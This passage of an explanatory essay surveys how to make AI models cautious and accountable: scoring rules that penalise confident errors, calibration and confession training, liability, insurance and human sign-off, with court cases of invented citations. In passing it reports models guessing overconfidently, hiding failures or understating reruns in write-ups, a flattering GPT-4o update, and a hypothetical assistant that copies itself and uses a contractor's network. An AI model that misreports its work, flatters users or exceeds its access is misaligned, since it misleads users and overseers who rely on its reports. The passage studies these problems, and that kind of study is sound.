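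In other experiments, models responded more to confidence thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when its instructions set a higher threshold, and when its own confidence was lower. But a model can respond to a threshold without following it accurately. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

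The threat in these experiments was lost points, not blame or review by a superior. Blame or review might work differently, although a model that tends to please could respond by guessing what the reviewer wants. Newer models may also be more cautious, as the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience suggest. A hospital shouldn't assume that a warning about patients' lives will make its model more careful, but it can test this by comparing the model's answers with and without the warning.

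### Exams that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models answer when they are unsure. A student who leaves an exam question blank gets no points, while a guess might earn some, and developers judge their models by similar tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

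Students also learn outside school that bluffing leads to embarrassment, as when they invent a friend's birthday. Kalai and colleagues write that models, however, are always in "test-taking" mode. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The errors begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but developers discourage abstaining when they select models for accuracy.

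Grading is one proposed cause of confident errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two others: no language model can be right on every possible input, which has been proved mathematically, and models are trained on the ratings of people who like to be agreed with. Despite the proof, a model can avoid confident errors by abstaining when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

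Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* with each question and score the answers as follows:

- right: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong: −*t*/(1 − *t*)

This penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*, by the same arithmetic as for the AA-Omniscience net score. For a model that is 60% sure, the results are:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if it answers | Better choice |
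|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.75, the model gains 0.6 points on average from being right and loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from being wrong. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip, because its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the most widely used benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because another specialised honesty test would have little influence while the others still rewarded guessing. Stating the threshold also specifies how cautious the model should be. If it were hidden, a cautious model would do well under some penalties and badly under others.

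Moon tested the stated rule on 12 versions of four small, openly available models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. This increase was due to the wording rather than the threshold. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but the abstention rate fell slightly, by less than one percentage point.

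Moon also reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' study, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering.

### Putting the penalty into training

A penalty has a more lasting effect if developers apply it during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which rewards guessing just as the benchmarks do.

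Mohamadi and colleagues changed the score to +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems with different penalties. These are the results per 100 problems, with what each version would score if a wrong answer cost the user one point or ten:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
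|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | almost 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers but only one right answer per hundred, a very good trade for almost any user. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the wrong answers but also about 26 right answers per hundred, which is worthwhile only where errors have serious consequences.

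Too large a penalty makes a model useless. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained another small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar limit in people, with the example of analysts who judge whether a country is developing nuclear weapons. When the evidence looks the same for guilty and innocent countries, pressure on the analysts can't prevent errors. It only changes whether they miss more weapons programmes or raise more false alarms.

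A model has to recognise which questions are hard for it, or a penalty will only make it abstain at random. On the logic puzzles, the version trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, so it had partly learned to distinguish them. Training with a penalty also gave good results on medical questions, including a set the model had not trained on.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model to follow whatever penalty the user stated. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models trained for a single penalty. A company that wants different levels of caution for questions about homework and drug doses may therefore need two models.

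Moon's attempt shows how fragile trained caution can be. He trained a small model, OLMo 3, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others too. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words," it answered more than 93%. Training with four thresholds made the model respond more sensibly to the threshold, but the same sentence still removed its caution. A careful employee doesn't start guessing when asked for a short answer, but a model might, so the institution needs to test the model's caution using the exact instructions its staff will use.

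### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train the model to state its confidence and let the user set the threshold. One model could then serve both the student and the pharmacist. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It combines the usual score for accuracy with the Brier score:

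reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term reduces the reward unless *q* equals *p*, so the reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term grows with *p*, so the reward is also higher when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if its stated confidence is 60% and 0.20 if it is 100%.

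Both terms are necessary. If training used only the Brier score, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the same answer scores 0. If Damani and colleagues had used the logarithmic score, another common rule, instead of the Brier score, the honest model in this example would have averaged −0.07, and the deliberately wrong answer would have scored higher.

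They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on questions of the same kind and on six unfamiliar sets, including trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

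| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration gap | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Trained for accuracy only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Trained with RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions, ordinary training had made calibration worse. RLCR more than halved the gap that ordinary training left, but the remaining 21 points is still a large gap. A hospital that used this model for a new kind of question could not trust the model's confidence without checking it.

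A second experiment, with mathematics problems, had a similar result. RLCR reduced the gap from 26 points to 10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On unfamiliar questions, the gap fell from 49 points to 25, while accuracy dropped slightly, from 52.5% to 50.9%. Damani and colleagues reduced the gap further, to 18 points, by first showing the model worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. But its accuracy on unfamiliar questions then fell to 43.8%, a large loss relative to the improvement in calibration.

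Changing the reward narrowed the gap much more than instructions did. Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for accuracy to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, and its gap on familiar questions fell only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model's gap was 9 points even without such an analysis. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combination of accuracy and Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

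Once a model states its confidence, a program can decide whether to submit the answer or withhold it. Wang and colleagues tried this with the models that had ignored the penalties for wrong answers, and all ten scored better on the hard exam questions. The average score for GPT-5-mini, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But none reached zero, the score for never answering, because they were still too confident.

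The program can correct for overconfidence using a sample of questions with known answers, but the sample must resemble the real work. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another set about more obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the program let through answers to 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had blocked them all. An institution should make this adjustment with its own cases and repeat it when the work changes.

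### Admitting mistakes

Fear of blame may make people more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide mistakes. Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

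In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to train models that, like NASA's scheme, separates reporting a fault from being punished for it. After answering, the model writes a "confession", a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer. But a person or another model has to judge whether the confession is honest, and a judge that misses the fault will reward a false denial.

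Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied what happens when training does not reward a model for admitting failure. They used a puzzle in which a small model has to combine four numbers to reach a target, so a program can easily check whether it succeeded. At the start, the model admitted its failures in about 68% of cases. They then trained it 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only success.

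The 20 trained models were similarly good at the puzzle, solving between 34% and 49%, but they differed widely in how often they admitted failure. One admitted 26% of its failures and another 90%. The average was 63%, close to the average before training. Ten models had become more likely to admit failure and ten less likely. Shame pushes people towards hiding mistakes, but this training had no consistent effect, and the direction in which each model changed was largely down to chance.

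Very small differences in training were enough to change how often a model admitted its failures. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a half-trained model and continued its training from that point ten times, changing only the random choices. The finished models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. That was the most extreme of eight such tests, but it shows that a developer who measures honesty in one version can't assume the next will be as honest, even if it is just as good at the task.

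The same instability appears in behaviour unrelated to failure. Feng and colleagues also taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it. After training, the frequency ranged from 0 to 90%. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This is some support for rewarding confessions directly, because behaviour stayed consistent when training specified when it should occur. Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles also made admissions more consistent, but made the small models worse at solving the puzzles.

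When a model doesn't admit a failure, it may have missed the failure or detected it without reporting it, and Feng and colleagues could not tell which from the model's silence. In one experiment, admissions became more consistent when they inserted the paragraph break that usually came before an admission, but not when they inserted a message stating that the attempt was wrong. Having information about the error was therefore not always enough for the model to report it.

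Confession training could help with errors that a model can detect, such as the reruns that Fable 5 recorded in its working notes but barely mentioned in its write-up. It can't directly expose an error that the model treats as correct. Pilots can't report mistakes they never noticed either, so aviation also relies on other evidence, such as flight recorders. Similarly, an agent's log can show that it never opened files it claims to have read. But if a model has learned the wrong dose of a drug, its log will look normal and its confession may be sincere, so somebody has to check the dose against another source.

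## Can reputation or liability discipline a model, or only its maker?

A penalty in training changes a model before anyone uses it, while reputation and liability penalize mistakes after they happen. The threat of a damaged reputation or liability is also supposed to make people more careful beforehand, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

### When confident advisers lose credibility

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested how a mistake affects a confident witness's credibility. In one experiment, described by the British Psychological Society, people read testimony about a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.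 In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that people judge witnesses by whether their confidence was justified, not by confidence or accuracy alone.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs and later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

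| | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Reputation worked well here because finding out the truth was free. In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants received no feedback and others had to pay for it. Sah and colleagues measured how far the advice moved each person:

influence = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

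A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Without feedback, confident advisers scored 0.93 and unconfident ones 0.60, whether or not they were right. When feedback cost one lottery ticket, participants bought it 22% of the times it was offered. Those with a confident adviser were less likely to ever buy it (35%, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one).

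Someone who asks a language model about a drug or a contract is usually in the position of the people in the experiments who had to pay to check the advice. Checking the answer takes time, and a confident answer makes checking seem less necessary, so a model that is often wrong can keep a good reputation for a long time. The experiments can't show whether the threat of losing credibility makes real advisers more careful, because the advisers in them were invented.

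### Does the threat of a lawsuit improve medical care?

Malpractice law offers a better test of deterrence because it involves real doctors, some of whom face a greater risk of being sued than others. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviews 37 studies of whether a greater risk of being sued is associated with better care. Some of the studies measured more than one outcome.

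| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures of safety and quality | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most studies found no effect, and the evidence in the last column was often limited. But *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warns that the review may understate the effect. The review grouped subtle changes in the law with very different measures of risk, such as insurance premiums. Doctors also tend to know little about the law, and their beliefs about their risk don't match their actual exposure, so they can't respond to changes they haven't noticed.

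Later evidence suggests that some deterrence exists. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five American states that, between 2003 and 2005, capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering. Preventable injuries in hospitals rose compared with states that made no such change. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes an estimate that these injuries rise by 16% after such caps. However, *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after caps, though it did find signs that care improved when the law began to expect a higher clinical standard.

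Perhaps doctors respond more to a clear standard than to the size of the damages, which would explain why Frakes and Jena saw an effect when the standard changed but not when the damages did. The evidence that lawsuits deter careless driving is also mixed, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Anyone who expects liability to make AI careful is relying on something that has worked only modestly, at best, with people.

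### Models can change their names

Reputation and liability depend on a lasting identity, which a doctor has. She can't easily take on a new identity, her licence number links her to past complaints, and she has savings and a career to lose. A language model has none of this by default. Its operator can copy it, its developer can replace it, and either can sell it under a new name.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue that AI agents lack "identity friction". People find it hard to change their fingerprints or their relationships, so they usually can't escape a penalty by changing identity. An AI agent could escape one by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. The nearest human equivalent is a "phoenix company", whose owners close an indebted business and reopen it under another name.

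Leibo and colleagues want institutions to rebuild this friction artificially, mainly for long-running agents that keep memories. A registrar could issue each agent a permanent identity and require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it causes harm. Companies that supply models could refuse to serve an agent that had lost its registration. This would matter most when the agent's owner has died or can't be found.

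The proposal has old precedents. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Roman slave owners could give a slave a separate business fund, and the owner's liability was limited to the fund's value. Both arrangements ensure that there is something to seize, so compensating a victim doesn't depend on what the defendant wants.

Arresting a ship can deter carelessness through its owner, who may hire a better captain after losing it. An AI agent without an owner has nobody to make such changes, so seizing its deposit would prompt more care only if the agent itself responded to the threat.

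### Companies run by AIs

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI agents can respond to such discipline. In its hypothetical example, someone in 2030 asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection.

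Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means linking an AI's act to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity means picking out a lasting AI agent with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They think the law needs both, for the same reason that it holds employees as well as employers responsible. An employer can't watch everything an employee does, but the employee can decide not to commit a crime.

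Thick identity is the harder problem. Suppose courts always punish Anna for what her twin Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna. The punishment gives Betty no reason to behave. A penalty has to fall on whatever has the goals, and with AI that might be a model, one copy of a model, a single conversation or a team of different models.

The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. The law would treat whatever an AI did with those permissions as the company's act, and a public register would name the human owners, which would solve the "thin" problem of tracing an AI's actions to the people behind it.

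Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to address the thick problem. Any agent with a goal needs resources, above all computing power. If the company owns those resources, an AI manager may lose access to them by sharing control with an AI that has different goals. They therefore expect managers to share control mainly with AIs that have the same goals, so that the company comes to act like one agent. If the company causes harm, it has to pay damages, leaving less for its goals, which should lead the AIs in charge to take precautions.

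### Would an agent take care?

Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties can work even if models want and fear nothing, because penalties only have to change which route serves a model's goal best. An agent that finds one route blocked tries another, and if its computer is slow, it may move the work elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues point out that even bacteria change course to avoid toxins, and they built an online simulation in which readers can vary the legal penalties and see how models respond.

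This answers the philosophical objection well, but the argument now depends on how agents actually behave. The models that Wang and colleagues tested answered nearly every hard question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. That penalty was lost points rather than lost computing power, and newer agents may respond better. Still, the result shows that a model can do a task competently while barely adjusting to a penalty described in its instructions.

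Another difficulty is that a lawsuit can take years, while an agent booking a flight finishes within minutes, so losing money later doesn't affect its chance of completing the task. The threat of losing money should work better on an agent that has to keep a warehouse stocked for years, provided it expects the company's money to remain available. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the human owner could take the money out and close the company.

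The company may also have too little to lose. Suppose an A-corp owns $10,000 and is considering an action with a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage.

- Expected harm to others: 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Expected loss to the company: 1% × $10,000 = $100

A precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $10,000 to everyone else but only $100 to the company. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the owners' liability to what they invested, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. They expect courts to make exceptions, for example when owners deliberately put in too little money. The deposit that Leibo and colleagues suggest would also help, if it were large enough.

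Arbel and colleagues' second argument doesn't require the agent to respond to anything. Companies that keep paying damages run out of money and disappear, while better-run ones survive. But companies can also survive because their mistakes stay hidden, and Sah and colleagues' second experiment suggests that confident advisers may be especially good at avoiding scrutiny.

#### Errors the agent doesn't know about

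An agent that is certain of a wrong dose sees no danger in giving it, so a larger penalty for that error changes nothing. A penalty can still help if it makes the agent check answers it is sure of. Checking is worthwhile when

cost of the check < fall in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an agent gets one dose in 500 wrong, and each wrong dose causes $50,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100 per dose. If looking up a dose costs $5 and catches half of the errors, it prevents $50 of expected harm, so it makes sense to look up every dose, including those that seem obvious.

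For this to work, somebody has to know that the error rate is one in 500. The agent usually can't tell during a single task, because it has no record of how its earlier answers turned out. The hospital that runs it or the company that made it can collect that record. They already have names, assets and a future, so it is easier to hold them liable than to create a new legal person that might respond to liability.

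### From damages to testing

A firm that expects to pay for a model's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The developer can train the model differently or test it longer. The deployer, such as a hospital, bank or airline, can restrict what the model does or add a check.

Suppose a deployer's model gives 100,000 answers a year, and 100 of them each cause $5,000 of harm. A check that costs $2 per answer would cost $200,000 a year and, if it prevented 60 of the harmful answers, would avoid $300,000 of harm. Society would gain from the check, but the firm would save money only if it expected to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. If half the victims discover the mistake and half of those can prove it, the firm pays for a quarter of the harm. The check would then save the firm $75,000, which is less than the $200,000 it costs.

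The loss also has to affect the people inside the firm who can act on it. The company pays the damages, but its engineers and managers decide when a model is ready. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses this problem for developers of the most powerful models. Companies that sign the voluntary code commit to deciding who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, since a risk owner with no budget for testing could do little.

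#### Where the chain breaks

Proof is often the hardest part of a liability claim. A patient may never learn that software influenced a decision, and if she does, she must still show that it caused her injury. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports a talk by Michelle Mello, who also led the malpractice review, and Neel Guha. Mello expects that a poor model whose workings nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. She also thinks hospitals may face more liability for tools that involve a person in the decision.

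These are predictions, not counts of lawsuits, but they are worrying. If Mello is right, a hospital that only wanted to avoid being sued might choose the worse model.

Contracts can also shift liability from developers to users through disclaimers. Mello advises hospitals to negotiate these disclaimers away while many vendors are competing for their business, but most individual customers can't bargain. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A bank that doesn't pay for its agent's mistakes has less financial reason to prevent them, though it may still worry about losing clients.

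### An airline's chatbot

A small Canadian case shows the chain working. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. He bought a ticket, and the airline's staff later told him that Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel.

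Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* reports that tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

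Moffatt's claim avoided most of the usual obstacles because he knew what the chatbot had told him, the correct policy was in writing, and he could calculate his loss. The award was far too small to justify the expense of better testing at a large airline, though the embarrassing publicity may have been a stronger incentive. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a clear example of a deployer paying for a confident mistake.

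An A-corp would give a company the separate entity that the tribunal refused to recognise. It would leave someone in Moffatt's position better off only if the entity had money and the airline could not use it to avoid liability for its own carelessness.

### Europe's new rules

European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new product liability directive into national law. As ActuIA explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it wasn't at fault. The victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. To make this easier, the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive also stops companies from using contracts to exclude this liability.

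It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. It treats software as a product, so a fault in a program that controls an insulin pump clearly counts. But under its preamble, information is not a product, so it is less clear how courts will treat a chatbot that works as designed and gives someone dangerous advice.

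The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, another planned EU law, which would have helped people who sue over carelessness. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the several companies that may contribute to a single AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to try again. One Green member objected to calling harmful AI innovative, comparing it with a phone charger that explodes.

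### Insurance

Most firms insure themselves against liability, so their incentive to be careful depends partly on how insurers set premiums. If every firm pays the same premium, a careless one gains little by improving. If the premium depends on how well a firm tests its models, a careless firm pays more every year, even though lawsuits are rare and uncertain.

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Others sell separate policies. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. An insurer has to measure how well the tool performs before it can sell such a policy, so it has a financial reason to act as an examiner.

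AI is awkward to insure because many customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the claims are unrelated, it can expect about ten and will almost never see more than 25. If all the hospitals use one model, and the only risk is a 1% chance of a hidden fault that causes a claim at every hospital, the average is still ten. But the insurer will usually pay nothing and occasionally face 1,000 claims at once. Excluding such claims from its policies protects the insurer from that outcome. Each hospital then bears its whole loss, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but victims may go unpaid if it can't afford the damages.

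### The reputation of a version

Reputation, like liability, can influence the people who make and choose models, but it won't shame the model itself. Customers can use a public record of errors to pick a better model, and a developer that loses customers has a reason to improve. Each model version needs its own record. In Confidence Bench, one of Google's Gemini 3.1 models was among the best and another was the worst, so a buyer could have learned very little from the maker's name.

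The track record of a single model version can be more precise than any person's. If graders check 10,000 of a model's answers and find that 5% are wrong, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. For a doctor with the same error rate and 100 reviewed cases, the margin is about four points, and few doctors have even that many cases reviewed. Anyone can also consult the model's record for free, and similar free feedback exposed overconfident advisers in Sah and colleagues' experiments. But the record covers only the questions the graders asked, and a hospital's own cases may be harder.

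When the developer releases a new version, the precise record still describes the old one, which customers may no longer be able to use. Feng and colleagues found that even models trained in the same way can differ widely in how often they admit failure, so the new version needs its own record, just as it needs a new test.

Customers can keep separate records only if they know when the version changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A hospital that logged its errors under "GPT-4o" would have mixed two models in one record, which is why Mello advises hospitals to write down exactly which version they use.

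## Does a person who must sign off catch the errors?

Fines, lawsuits and lost licences can make people more careful, but there is little evidence that they do the same for models. The usual remedy is to require a person who faces these penalties to approve the model's output before it is used. For example, a doctor approves the prescription or a lawyer signs the brief, and that person is responsible for any mistakes.

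Sign-off prevents errors only if the person signing has time to read the output, the competence to recognise a mistake, evidence that doesn't come from the model, and the authority to refuse. In its draft of the AI Act, the European Commission asked for overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but Laux (2023) points out in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that it gave little guidance on what would make their oversight effective.

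A person who signs off on an algorithm's output may have little real power to overrule it. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth said the algorithm did not decide coverage. But employees who must stay within 1% of a prediction can do little to correct a bad one.

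### Invented cases in court

Courts are a good place to see the effect of requiring a signature, because lawyers have the training to spot a bad citation, can look up the cases they cite, and may refuse to sign. They also risk fines, professional discipline and public embarrassment.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Appeals courts now quote to lawyers the judge's statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" according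 to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison writes that he originally hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, a hope he now calls naive. Courts have since issued standing orders, and bar associations have published ethics opinions and run courses, but Pfefferkorn writes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists.

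A Florida appeal decided in August 2026 shows that a warning may not stop a lawyer from filing more errors. In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2026), Judge Rothstein-Youakim counted 46 hallucinations in two briefs by one lawyer, Kenneth Keefe. At least 31 were real cases that he cited or quoted for things they do not contain. For example, he cited a decision about whether a houseboat counts as a homestead as authority on buying property in good faith. After the bank's lawyers pointed out that two of his cases had nothing to do with his argument, he filed a reply brief with 15 more hallucinations, including a case that did not exist.

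Keefe said he had not fully appreciated that AI tools could produce false citations. The judge thought this defied belief three years after *Mata*. The court fined him $1,000 for misusing AI and $500 for answering late, ordered him to pay some of the bank's legal fees and referred him to the state bar. In June 2026, after Keefe's filings but before the ruling, an amendment to Florida's rules took effect. Anyone who signs a filing now vouches that its authorities exist and are accurately cited. According to Rothstein-Youakim, a signature already implied this under the old rules.

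Extra signatures don't necessarily help. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of one side's lawyers had broken the rules by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented legal authority that nobody had checked. Four of them paid a total of $12,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026). When five lawyers sign a document, each can easily assume that another has read the cases.

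Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them in autumn 2026. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him seems fair, but by his account, the brief carried his name when he'd had almost no time to check it.

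Some of the lawyers caught filing AI errors had a great deal to lose. Rudy Renfer had been a federal prosecutor in North Carolina for 17 years when he filed an AI-drafted brief full of hallucinations. He lost his job in March 2026, and a judge publicly reprimanded him the next month, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026). Another lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place, according to the blogger Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

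Lack of time is the most likely reason that people who sign off miss errors. Judge Scott Schlegel, who serves on an American Bar Association task force on AI, told AFP that lawyers should "just do your job and read the cases". But The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), which carries the interview, also names time pressure as part of the problem. Lawyers use AI largely to save time, and reading every case uses up some of the time saved. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that confirming the citations are real is not enough. A competent lawyer "must also read and reason", it wrote in an order quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

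Some penalties give opposing lawyers a financial reason to check citations, which catches errors even when the signer does not fear the fine. In autumn 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### What the count says about deterrence

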